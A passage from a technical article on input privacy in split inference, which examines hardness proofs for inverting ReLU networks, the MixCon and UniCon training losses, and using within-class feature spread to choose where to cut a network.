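An algorithm that doesn't run in polynomial time may still be slow only for very large networks, so Li and colleagues added a corollary with an exponential lower bound on the time that approximate inversion takes. The corollary assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

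The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found an algorithm that runs in

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0, so no such c exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies verified their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

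The corollary has therefore lost its premise. Inverting some networks may still take exponential time, but the corollary no longer gives a reason to think so. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), conclusions drawn from ETH are not false just because ETH is. Duman Keles and Hegde's lower bounds for approximate inversion have the same problem, because they rest partly on ETH and partly on its stronger version, SETH, which fails along with it. Li and colleagues' result that assumes NP ≠ RP stands, because the new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

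A weaker exponential bound might also hold despite the new algorithm. The algorithm's exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. Ignoring the unknown constant, the factor that multiplies n is about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For large n, the running time still exceeds 2^(n^0.99). Someone could therefore assume that 3-SAT takes at least that long and try to derive a slightly weaker corollary, provided that the translation into a network adds few enough variables.

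The refutation does not provide an inversion attack either. The proof by Li and colleagues translates 3-SAT into network inversion, but an attacker who wanted to use a 3-SAT algorithm would have to translate inversion into 3-SAT. That translation can require many more variables, which can cancel the gain. Fortnow gives this as the reason the algorithm yields nothing new for two other well-known hard problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman.

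In any case, the algorithm offers no speed-up at realistic sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the original paper's parameters that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on all formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

### Feature distance is missing from the proof

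The largest gap between the theorem and the claim is that the hardness proof never uses Δ_H, the largest feature distance among the chosen pairs. The proof uses a similar symbol, Δᵢ, for how far one input number is from −1 or 1. The idea that an input is hard to recover when the features lie close together therefore remains an intuition, whether or not ETH holds.

A small change to the hard network can move its features much further apart without making it easier to invert. If the second layer multiplies every clause output by 1,000, two inputs made of −1s and 1s that fail different clauses have features 1,000 times further apart. Normalising the features to length 1 hardly reduces this, because the copied outputs account for almost all of the length. But the clause targets are still zero, so the same inputs reach them, and finding one is no easier than before.

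The earlier example with an added coordinate of 100 shows the reverse: the features became much less separated without becoming harder to invert.

To support the claim, a theorem would have to show that the attacker's work or error grows as Δ_H shrinks. These two examples show that no such theorem holds for all networks, so a theorem of this kind would need a further assumption, for instance about the noise in the features or about what training erases when it pulls the features together.

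### Networks that are easy to invert

The hardness theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no fast algorithm works on every two-layer network. The hard networks in the proof are translated logic formulas with at least ten quadrillion copied outputs for each variable, so an image classifier may be much easier to invert.

Li and colleagues themselves note that an attacker can invert a one-layer ReLU network in polynomial time. In the method Lei and colleagues describe, each output gives a condition on the input. An output of 3 means that the weighted sum before ReLU was exactly 3, which gives a linear equation. An output of 0 means that the sum was zero or negative, which gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds an input that satisfies all the conditions, though it may not be the original if several inputs do. The difficulty can arise with a second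 layer, because the attacker no longer sees the first layer's outputs and has to work out which of its neurons were active.

Adding layers does not always make a network hard to invert. Lei and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the exact input of a random network of any depth in polynomial time, with high probability, if every layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. The attacker solves the last layer first and works backwards, and the added width supplies enough equations at each step. For example, a colour photo of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so the first layer would need about 25,800 neurons. Around half of them are active for any given photo, and each active neuron supplies one equation, so the attacker has about 12,900 equations for 12,288 unknowns.

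The difficulty also depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a factor such as 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero as ReLU does, so an attacker can recover them by dividing by that factor. If each layer's weights also preserve all input directions, the attacker can invert the whole network one layer at a time.

Trained image networks fit neither extreme. Training makes their weights non-random, and their layers often get narrower from one to the next, so the guarantee for random networks does not apply. Nothing suggests that they resemble translated logic formulas either. The block-by-block attack by Dong and colleagues shows that depth alone does not make a trained network hard to invert in practice.

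Inversion is provably easy for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost never share a hidden state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that there is a single correct answer, but that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently". SipIt, the attack by Nikolaou and colleagues, is fast because it can confirm each token before moving on to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs at most a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt, whereas testing whole prompts could take 50,000²⁰. A 3-SAT formula can't be solved one clause at a time in this way, because a truth value that satisfies one clause may make a later one impossible to satisfy.

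Computational hardness is also a problem for defenders. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network resists inversion is co-NP-complete, as hard as confirming that a logic formula has no satisfying assignment. So unless P = NP, no fast test can decide for every network whether it resists inversion. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is still this hard when the outputs are known to come from some input, as they always do in split inference.

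## How does a consistency loss reduce separability, and what did it achieve?

MixCon is an extra term in a network's training objective that pulls the features of inputs from different classes towards each other until they reach a chosen distance. Li and colleagues designed it to hinder input reconstruction by applying their idea about pairwise separation. The hardness theorem in the same paper doesn't involve feature distances, so the case for MixCon depends on its experiments.

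The extra loss term is used only during training. Afterwards, the phone runs its layers as it would without MixCon, with no added noise or encryption, and sends the server a feature vector of the same size. The only drawback for the user is any accuracy the network lost in training.

### One training step

For a pair of inputs from different classes, x_i and x_j, let

dist = ‖h(x_i) − h(x_j)‖²

be the squared distance between their features, after rescaling each feature vector to length 1. MixCon is an average over p such pairs:

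L_MixCon = (1/p) · Σ (dist + β/dist).

The first part, dist, is large when the two features are far apart. The second part, β/dist, is large when they are very close. The training program minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_MixCon,

where L_class is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

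A training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the phone's layers, h, to compute their features.
2. It rescales the features to length 1, pairs images from different classes and averages dist + β/dist over the pairs.
3. It runs the features through the server's layers, g, and computes the cross-entropy of the answers.
4. It adds the two losses, with λ as the weight of the second, and uses backpropagation to find how each weight in the network affects the total.
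5. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The MixCon term depends only on the weights of h, the layers on the phone. Training therefore updates the phone's layers using both losses and the server's layers using only cross-entropy.

Suppose two images from different classes have the features a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), so that dist is 0.40, and let β be 0.0001. The gradient of the pair's loss with respect to a is

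2 · (1 − β/dist²) · (a − b),

which is about (0.4, −1.2). With λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the step moves a by (−0.02, 0.06) and moves b by the same amount in the opposite direction. After rescaling to length 1, dist is 0.27. If the two features had started very close together, with a dist of 0.005, the bracket would have been −3 and the step would have pushed them apart. In a real network a step changes the weights of h, which moves the features indirectly, and cross-entropy may be pushing the same two images apart.

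### The distance that β sets

The preferred distance follows from a short calculation. Write D for dist. The loss for one pair is D + β/D, and its derivative is

1 − β/D².

The first derivative of the loss is zero when D = √β. The second derivative, 2β/D³, is positive, so the loss reaches its minimum there, with a value of 2√β. Because D is a squared distance, the distance itself at this minimum is the fourth root of β. For β = 10⁻⁴, the squared distance is 0.01, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is 0.02.

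For vectors of length 1, a distance is also an angle. Two such vectors at an angle θ have a squared distance of 2 − 2·cos θ, which gives these values:

| β | Preferred squared distance | Preferred distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60° |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.8° |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |

β sets the point at which the consistency loss stops pulling features together, and λ sets the weight of that loss relative to the classification loss. If λ is very small, cross-entropy can keep the features much further apart than β specifies. If λ is zero, training is the same as it would be without the consistency loss.

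Accuracy can stay high after a large reduction in distance because g can magnify the differences that remain. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the features, and the scores of two images must differ by 5 for a confident answer. If the features are perpendicular, and so 1.41 apart, the weight vector needs a length of at least 3.5, and if they are only 0.1 apart, it needs a length of at least 50. A network can learn such weights, although many designers add a penalty to training that discourages large ones.

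With β = 0, the second part of the loss disappears and nothing in MixCon stops features from being pulled together. When Li and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two classes, all the features became identical. The server then received the same vector for every input and could give only one answer, so accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. Cross-entropy resists this collapse, so β = 0 need not cause it for every λ. Any positive β prevents it for the paired images, because β/dist grows without limit as dist approaches zero.

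The loss penalizes features that are too close much more heavily than features that are too far apart. Suppose β = 10⁻⁴ and 100 pairs are all at the preferred distance, so the average loss is 0.02. If one pair moves out to a squared distance of 1, the average rises only to 0.03. If that pair instead moves in to a squared distance of 0.000001, the average rises to 1.02. Training can therefore lower the average while a few pairs stay far apart. Li and colleagues link invertibility to Δ_H, the largest distance among the chosen pairs, so if they are right, the images in those few pairs remain vulnerable to inversion.

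A low MixCon loss also does not prove that the network has removed information. A network could reach the preferred distance by giving every feature vector the same large extra coordinate, as in the earlier example, although nobody has shown that trained networks do this.

### Two arrangements with the same loss

Even when the loss is at its minimum, the features of each class can be arranged in different ways. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and every image of A is exactly 0.1 from every image of B.

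All images of A could share one feature vector and all images of B another, with the two vectors 0.1 apart. The features would then reveal only an image's class.

The features of A could also lie on a circle of radius 0.071 in the first two coordinates, and those of B on a circle with the same centre and radius in the next two. A constant fifth coordinate brings every vector to length 1. By Pythagoras, any point on one circle is √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.1 from any point on the other. But an image's position on its circle can now carry information about that image, such as the angle of a face.

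| Arrangement | Squared distance between an A and a B | Between-class separation | R_c² of each class | MixCon loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Two circles | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The server's layers could distinguish the classes in both cases, in the second based on which coordinates vary. An attacker could recover far more from the second. Both have the same pairwise separation between classes, so that number alone isn't enough to determine how well an individual input is protected.

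MixCon limits the spread within each class. The average squared distance between a point of A and a point of B includes both classes' spreads, so if training brings that average down to 0.01, the two spreads together can't exceed 0.01. This assumes that the pairs cover all combinations of A and B, which happens over time if the program shuffles the images and pairs them again in each batch. If each image always kept the same partner, partners could be close together while the classes stayed just as spread out. A loss on pairs from different classes therefore tends to tighten each class as well as bring the classes together, which makes it hard to say which effect protects the input.

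### Results on synthetic data and small images

Li and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data, where the inputs are lists of numbers and a mean squared error is easy to interpret. The attack's error was 1.92 against the ordinary network and 2.08 against the network trained with MixCon.

That is an increase of 8%, but it is better to measure from the error of an attack that gets no information from the features. The collapsed network with β = 0 provides this baseline because its features are the same for every input. The attack's error there was 2.35. Compared with that, the ordinary network's features lowered the error by 0.43 and the MixCon network's by 0.27, so by this measure MixCon removed a little over a third of what the attacker gained from the features. However, the 2.35 figure is specific to this attack, whose search ends somewhere arbitrary when the features are uninformative.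 An attacker who ignores the features and always guesses the average input may well have a lower error.

Li and colleagues ran the image tests on standard sets of small pictures. They trained LeNet5, a small image network from the 1990s, to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). They trained VGG16, a much larger network with 16 layers, to classify the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They then scored the reconstructions of 100 test images.

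MixCon did best on the handwritten digits, where the average SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.64 to 0.14 and test accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.6%. On CIFAR-10, SSIM fell from 0.53 to 0.33 and accuracy from 92.03% to 91.70%. The protection was weak on the house numbers, where SSIM fell only from 0.76 to 0.61.

Accuracy was slightly lower with MixCon in both of the cases with figures, but on MNIST the number of errors rose by more than half. Of the 10,000 test images, the ordinary network misclassified about 90 and the MixCon network about 140. On CIFAR-10, which also has 10,000 test images, the errors rose from 797 to 830. Chance could produce a difference of about that size between two equally good networks, so MixCon may not have reduced accuracy there.

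MixCon lowered the average SSIM but still protected some images poorly. The best-recovered house number had an SSIM of 0.84, higher than the average of 0.76 without any defence. A test on 100 images is also too small to find rare failures reliably. If 1% of all images were almost fully recoverable, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. In a service with millions of users, the worst case could be much worse than the worst of these 100.

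### Lost information or a harder search?

A lower SSIM can come from features that contain less of the image, or from a search that fails to find what they contain. Rounding errors are unlikely to explain the lower score, because the distance between two features shrinks only by a factor of 14, from 1.41 to 0.1.

The search can fail simply because the attacker's settings no longer suit the network, in particular α, the weight of the penalty on unnatural images. In an ordinary network, a candidate whose features are perpendicular to the true ones has a squared mismatch of 2. Once MixCon has reached its target, a picture of a different class has a squared mismatch of only 0.01, so the same α gives the penalty 200 times as much weight relative to the mismatch. The search may then return a smooth, plausible picture of the wrong thing, because correcting it would raise the penalty by more than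 it would lower the mismatch.

The SSIM scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. An attacker can respond by reducing α, taking larger steps or searching for longer, so a comparison between two networks is fair only if the attack is tuned separately for each. A trained decoder is another check, since it learns from examples how much to magnify each feature. If well-tuned attacks of both kinds fail, that is better evidence that MixCon has made the network discard part of the image.

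### Mixing classes or tightening them?

Li and colleagues also tested UniCon, a variant of MixCon that pulls together the features of inputs from the same class. Its results cast doubt on the idea, suggested by MixCon's name, that bringing different classes together is what protects the input.

UniCon lowered the average SSIM on MNIST from 0.64 to 0.31 and reached 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST. MixCon did better on MNIST, reaching 0.14, but UniCon achieved two thirds of that improvement without pulling any two classes together.

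UniCon and MixCon both pull features of the same class closer together, but only MixCon also pulls different classes towards each other. The average squared distance between the features of two random images from the same class is 2R_c². UniCon reduces this quantity directly, while MixCon reduces the sum of the squared separation between two classes and both of their spreads.

This extra movement probably hides little about an individual image. Suppose training shifts every feature of class A by the same vector, so that A ends up closer to B. An attacker who knows an image's class can undo the shift by subtracting that vector. The attacker does know the class, because the server computes it, with 98.6% accuracy in the MNIST test. With ten equally common classes, the label carries about 3.3 bits of information, far less than a picture contains.

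MixCon's advantage over UniCon on MNIST could still be real, because MixCon may have tightened the classes more. It may also have made the search more likely to end at the wrong digit, for the reason given above, in which case a better-tuned attack would remove some of the advantage. Or one network may have had stronger settings than the other. Each loss was compared at only one value of λ and β, which doesn't show the best that either can do.

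A direct test would train several networks with the same within-class spread but different between-class separation, and attack each with well-tuned searches and decoders. If the reconstructions were equally good, tightening would explain the protection. If they got worse as the classes moved closer, mixing would have an effect of its own. The published results don't include this comparison.

Li and colleagues suggest that mixing classes might also hide the labels, which are a different secret from the input. It can't hide them from a server that runs g and computes the label itself, but it might hide them from someone who intercepts the features without having g.

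Moving clusters of features closer together does not make them harder to tell apart if the clusters shrink in proportion. Two clusters that are 0.1 apart are as easy to separate as two that are ten times as large and 1 apart. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in split learning, where an attacker can infer labels by clustering the features or by training a new final part of the network on a few labelled examples. Its loss pushes the features of each class outwards, towards the boundary with the other classes, so that they no longer form a compact group that a few examples can represent. This spreads each class out to hide labels, whereas UniCon draws each class in to hide inputs, so a loss that protects one may make the other easier to infer.

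### An earlier loss that pushed classes apart

Before MixCon, Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2017) used a loss on pairs of features for privacy in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics*. Their loss also pulled features of the same class together, but it pushed different classes apart, while MixCon brings them closer.

Their example is a phone app that has to determine whether a photo shows a man or a woman, without telling the server who it is. If the photos of k different men have k distinct feature vectors, an attacker who learns the reverse mapping can recover each photo. If all k photos have the same feature vector, the attacker has to choose among k people. To move the network in that direction, Osia and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of photos with this loss:

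- ‖f₁ − f₂‖² if the photos belong to the same class;
- max(0, margin − ‖f₁ − f₂‖)² if they belong to different classes.

Here f₁ and f₂ are the features of the two photos. The first line pulls features of the same class together however close they already are, so it is smallest when each class shrinks to a single point. The second line pushes features of different classes apart until the distance between them reaches the chosen margin.

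The researchers took a VGG16 network that recognised gender with 94.0% accuracy and split it between phone and server at one of three late layers. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy to 92.7% at the two earlier splits and 93.5% at the last. To test whether the features still identified people, they froze the phone's layers and trained new server layers to recognise 100 celebrities. At the last split, the new layers recognised the right person 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 equally common people. Without the fine-tuning, face recognition was far more accurate at every split.

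They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the photos. It recovered most of the original images from the ordinary network's features. Its reconstructions from the fine-tuned features showed a person of the right gender with a distorted identity. Osia and colleagues judged these images by eye and gave no SSIM scores, so the size of the effect cannot be compared with MixCon's. Face recognition is also a narrower test than reconstruction, because features that fail to identify a person might still contain the background or the lighting.

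Even so, the result is evidence against the need to move classes closer together, because Osia and colleagues increased the separation between classes and still made individual people harder to identify. Along with UniCon, this suggests that tightening each class matters more than bringing the classes together.

Pushing classes apart also helps the server classify correctly when the phone adds noise to its features. Suppose each of two classes is a single point, the phone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature, and the server picks the nearer point. The server is wrong about 16% of the time if the points are 0.1 apart, and almost never if they are 1.41 apart. The same noise hides small differences within a class in both cases. When Osia and colleagues added more noise, gender recognition lost accuracy more slowly in the fine-tuned network than in the ordinary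 one. MixCon moves classes closer together, so accuracy would suffer sooner if a designer combined it with noise, or with coarse rounding to save bandwidth.

The tighter classes were also easier to compress. Osia and colleagues reduced the features at the middle cut to six numbers, using a standard method that keeps the directions in which features vary most. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.0%, but the fine-tuned network still reached 92.9%. Six numbers are too few to store a detailed photo, although they may be enough to narrow down who is in it.

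### Small images, few attacks and no replication

MixCon's results come from pictures of 28 or 32 pixels on a side, which contain between 784 and 3,072 numbers. A photo of 64 by 64 pixels has four times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 picture. With the same network design, the protection differed so much between MNIST and the house numbers that the results give little basis for predicting how well MixCon would protect faces or medical images. The results also cover only input reconstruction. Mixup is a different method, which blends training images and their labels. It had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight tests of class reconstruction in *Confidently Wrong* (2026).

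Li and colleagues tested MixCon against only a few attacks, none of them designed to defeat it. An attacker who knows about the loss could retune the search or train a decoder on the network's features, and a defence has to withstand adaptive attacks like these.

No independent test of MixCon appears to have been published. The closest is a 2023 study by Li, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind MixCon. *GAN You See Me?* tests an attack against seven other defences, including the loss by Osia and colleagues, on networks that classify face photos of 64 by 64 pixels. The attack searches among the outputs of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. The study reports that the attack revealed private information even with the defences in place.

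Their results without any defence show how much a score depends on the attack. On the same features from the middle of the network, an earlier search attack had an average LPIPS of 0.298, and the search with StyleGAN had 0.140 (lower is closer). A version that first trains an encoder to find a good starting point reached an SSIM of 0.833, compared with 0.685 for an ordinary decoder on the same features. These gains are about as large as the protection MixCon gave on the house numbers and CIFAR-10, but the images and networks differ, so the figures can't simply be subtracted from each other.

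Attacks have also become easier to carry out since then. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes one that doesn't need the network's weights. It translates the features into an image generator's internal code, then corrects that code in one pass, without a long search for each photo. The attacker only has to query the phone's layers to collect fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features, less than 0.32% of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of over a million photos. Because the attack learns the translation from examples, small distances between features don't necessarily slow it down as they do a gradient search. MixCon would protect against it only to the extent that training has removed information about the image from the features.

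## Do tight, well-separated classes hide the individual input?

At one extreme, h, the layers that run on the phone, could output only the class label, as a list with a 1 in the place for "cat" and zeros elsewhere. Any two classes are then 1.41 apart, no class has any spread, and the server learns only that the photo shows a cat. At the other extreme, h could output the photo unchanged. The server then receives the whole photo, but the classes are thoroughly mixed because photos of cats and photos of dogs overlap heavily as lists of pixels.

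A third encoder could send the photo together with its label multiplied by a million. Its classes would be very far apart compared with their spread, yet an attacker could still recover the whole photo. Between-class separation on its own neither exposes an input nor protects it. Leakage depends on whether inputs of the same class still produce features that differ in a way an attacker can read.

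Information theory makes this exact. The information that the features carry about the input is I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z). If every input has one definite class Y, this splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The information that features carry about an input has two parts. The first is what they reveal about the class, which is at most 3.3 bits for ten classes and 9 bits for 530. The second is what they reveal about the input to someone who already knows the class, which can be tens of thousands of bits for a photo.

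### Splitting the variance

The variance of the features splits in a similar way. With μ as the average of all N features,

(1/N)·Σ ‖z_i − μ‖² = Σ (N_c/N)·‖μ_c − μ‖² + Σ (N_c/N)·R_c².

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first sum measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and the second is the average spread within classes.

Suppose class A has points at (0, −2) and (0, 2), and class B has points at (3, −2) and (3, 2). The overall average is (1.5, 0), so the between-class variance is 2.25, the within-class variance is 4 and the total is 6.25. Shrinking each class towards its own average by a factor of ten leaves the between-class variance at 2.25 but reduces the within-class variance to 0.04 and the total to 2.29. The total drops by less than two thirds, although the part that distinguishes members of a class drops to a hundredth of what it was.

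Training a classifier tends to produce tight, well-separated classes. Late in training, the last-layer features of each class gather around their class average, a pattern called neural collapse. *Feature Learning in Deep Classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (2023) documents a partial form in earlier layers, where the ratio of within-class to between-class covariance falls with depth. A fully collapsed layer would behave like the encoder that sends only the label. But the ratio can also fall because the classes move apart, which erases no information about the individual input. The collapse is also strongest in the last layers, when the phone has already done nearly all the computation.

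### From within-class spread to uncertainty about the input

Liu and Zhu (2025), in *Golden Partition Zone*, proposed cutting the network where the within-class spread drops sharply. With further co-authors, they revised the paper in May 2026 under the title *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, and the results below come from the revision. Their argument concerns input reconstruction and consists of a lower bound on H(X|Z):

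1. The features cannot carry more information about the input than they contain in total, so H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − H(Z).
2. For a given total variance V, the entropy of d features is highest if they follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. This limits H(Z) to (d/2)·log₂(2πe·V/d) + κ, where κ corrects for the finite precision in which a computer stores numbers.
3. H(Z) is also at most the entropy of the label, H(Y), plus the largest entropy of the features within any one class. Applying step 2 inside that class replaces V by R_c².

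The result is two bounds, in bits:

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − (d/2)·log₂(2πe·V/d) − κ

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − (d/2)·log₂(2πe·R_c²/d) − H(Y) − κ

Liu and Zhu apply the first to "feature-level" layers, which still describe the image, and the second to "decision-level" layers, which mainly encode the class. They call the change from one to the other the representational transition.

Both bounds hold at every layer, so the derivation doesn't need a transition, but which bound is higher can change. The second exceeds the first by (d/2)·log₂(V/R_c²) − H(Y) bits. In the four-point example, this difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 bits before shrinking, so using the within-class spread makes the bound worse. After shrinking, it is 5.8 − 1 = 4.8 bits, so using the spread improves the bound. R_c² therefore becomes useful once the variance within classes is a small share of the total. In a layer with 8,192 features, halving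 R_c² raises the second bound by 4,096 bits.

### A bound that can fall below zero

A higher lower bound on the uncertainty H(X|Z) doesn't prove that the uncertainty itself is higher. For example, the true value could be 6 when the bound is 5, but 10 when the bound is only 3. Within one network, H(X|Z) can never fall with depth, by the data processing inequality, because later layers compute their features from earlier ones. It doesn't have to rise, though, because if every input keeps its own distinct features, H(X|Z) is zero at every layer, however tight the classes become.

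The bound can also easily be too weak to guarantee anything, as Liu and Zhu acknowledge. Suppose a layer has 8,192 features, each varying over a range of 0.01 around the value 1. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so each feature can take about 84,000 values, or 16.4 bits. Together the features can hold about 134,000 bits. A colour photo of 64 by 64 pixels contains at most 98,304 bits, so the guaranteed uncertainty is about minus 36,000 bits. This calculation guarantees some uncertainty only if the range is below 0.0005.

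Scale is a further problem, because halving every feature divides R_c² by four and so appears to raise the bound by 8,192 bits. No information is lost, because the gaps between neighbouring 32-bit numbers also halve and κ grows by the same 8,192 bits. Liu and Zhu treat κ as a constant for a given precision and number of features. The bound stays valid if that constant is large enough, but a drop in R_c² from one layer to the next may then partly reflect a change of scale. If the phone instead rounds its features to a fixed step, tightening a class does remove information, since fewer steps fit inside the class.

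The theory therefore gives a reason to look at within-class spread, but only attacks can show how much a particular cut protects.

### Choosing the cut layer

Liu and Zhu's method passes a batch of labelled images through the network and calculates R_c² at each candidate layer. It averages R_c² over the classes, divides by the number of features, and computes the percentage drop from one candidate layer to the next.

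Suppose the results at five layers are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. The drops from each layer to the next are 10%, 33%, 8% and 64%. The largest drop, at the fifth layer, marks the peak of the transition. The largest drop before it, at the third layer, marks a possible start. The drop at the fourth layer is below a threshold of 20%, so the method places the transition at the fifth layer alone. If that drop had been 25%, the method would have returned the third through fifth layers.

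Dividing by the number of features matters because a layer with fewer features tends to have a smaller total spread, but it doesn't correct for scale. A layer that multiplied everything by 0.1 would produce a 99% drop and look like an ideal place to cut.

In IR-152, a network with 152 layers, the method and the attacks both located the transition between blocks 48 and 49. They agreed less closely in VGG19. The attacks showed a transition zone starting between blocks 17 and 26 and ending between blocks 39 and 43, while the method located the start between blocks 26 and 30 and the peak between blocks 30 and 39. The method's results were stable when Liu and Zhu changed the random batch or retrained the network.

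### How well the attacks did at each depth

Liu and Zhu trained both networks on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. The attacker trained a decoder on about 10,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures. For comparison, Liu and Zhu gave a decoder only IR-152's final ten class scores. This setup is close to the encoder that sends only the label.

| Cut | Features sent | Test MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
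| IR-152, block 8 | 32,768 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| IR-152, block 25 | 16,384 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 40 | 16,384 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 48 | 16,384 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| IR-152, block 49 | 8,192 | 0.055 | 0.53 |
| IR-152, block 50 | 8,192 | 0.057 | 0.52 |
| VGG19, block 17 | 65,536 | 0.014 | 0.81 |
| VGG19, block 26 | 65,536 | 0.049 | 0.56 |
| VGG19, block 30 | 32,768 | 0.066 | 0.45 |
| VGG19, block 39 | 32,768 | 0.137 | 0.25 |
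| VGG19, block 52 | 8,192 | 0.162 | 0.26 |
| IR-152, class scores only | 10 | 0.169 | 0.28 |

The MSE values for these colour pictures are three times what the accompanying PSNR values imply, probably because they sum the error over the three colour channels. If so, an MSE of 0.018 means a typical error of 8% of the brightness range in each channel, 0.057 means 14% and 0.137 means 21%. Liu and Zhu regard any reconstruction with an MSE below 0.02 as high-quality.

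Between blocks 25 and 48 of IR-152, depth alone gave no extra protection. IR-152 is a residual network, so each block adds its output to its input, and image details can pass through many blocks almost unchanged. At block 49 the reconstruction error triples, but the number of features also halves, from more than the image's 12,288 values to fewer. It is therefore unclear whether tighter classes or the smaller layer caused the increase.

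VGG19 gives cleaner evidence. Its reconstruction error rises 3.6-fold between blocks 17 and 26 and doubles between blocks 30 and 39, although the number of features stays the same within each range. Block 39 still outputs more than twice as many numbers as the input image contains, so the size of the output can't explain the poor reconstruction. Either the network has discarded the details or it has encoded them in a form that the decoder couldn't learn to decode.

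The attacker's error with the class scores alone is a baseline for judging how far each network has moved towards sending only the label. With the features from VGG19's block 39, the error is only about a fifth lower than this baseline. With those from IR-152's block 50, it is two thirds lower, so these features still reveal much more than the class, even though they come after the supposed transition.

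At block 50 of IR-152, the attacker's decoder had an error of 0.021 on its own training pictures and 0.057 on new ones. The features evidently differed enough for the decoder to fit its training pictures quite well, but 10,000 examples weren't enough for it to generalize. An attacker with more pictures might therefore do better. At block 39 of VGG19, the errors were 0.120 on training pictures and 0.137 on new ones. That decoder couldn't fit even its training pictures, which is better evidence that the details are missing or very hard to extract.

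Liu and Zhu also strengthened the attacks on IR-152 by adding processed copies of the features and attention layers to the decoder. The error fell from 0.018 to 0.012 at block 40 and from 0.057 to 0.049 at block 50. The input was still harder to reconstruct from the later cut, although all of these attacks used similar decoders and the same limited data.

### Faces, digits and the look of a class

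The kind of picture also affects how much is hidden. Liu and Zhu trained VGG19 to recognise 530 people and attacked it with a decoder trained on photos of other people. The reconstruction error began to rise around block 26 and climbed steeply after block 30. In the deepest layers, the reconstructions became one representative frontal face for each person, which lost the pose in the individual photo but still showed what the person looks like.

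Handwritten digits could still be reconstructed well late in the network. At VGG19's block 43, a decoder trained on other digits reached an SSIM of 0.86, compared with 0.27 for CIFAR-10 pictures. Two handwritten sevens look much more alike than two photos of ships, so knowing the class already reveals much of the image. When the attacker could train only on letters or Japanese characters, the SSIM at that block fell to about 0.6.

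### What a late cut costs the phone

Cutting VGG19 at block 30 puts 2.5% of the network's parameters on the phone, while cutting IR-152 at block 49 puts 78% there. On Liu and Zhu's test processor, the phone's part of VGG19 took 2.7 milliseconds per picture and used 1.2 joules, compared with 16.1 milliseconds and 6.3 joules for IR-152.

The phone's share of VGG19's parameters understates its share of the computation, because most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers at the end, which need little computation. Counting the operations in each layer shows that the phone does about 58% of the arithmetic up to block 30, and about 84% up to block 39. The input is also much less protected at block 30, where the error is half that at block 39. A designer who relies on depth to hide the input therefore loses much of the saving in computation that split inference was meant to provide,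 even with the more favourable network.

### Label smoothing in split inference

Label smoothing can tighten classes without moving the cut. Liu and Zhu trained with a target of 0.7 for the right class and 0.033 for each of the nine others, instead of 1 and 0.

Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 99%. Under ordinary training the remaining gap is 0.01, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the features stop moving. Under smoothing the probability is 0.29 above its target, so training continues to adjust the features until the confidence comes down. For one gradient step of size γ, the change in spread is approximately

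ΔR_c² ≈ −(2γ/N_c)·Σ (z_i − μ_c)·g_i,

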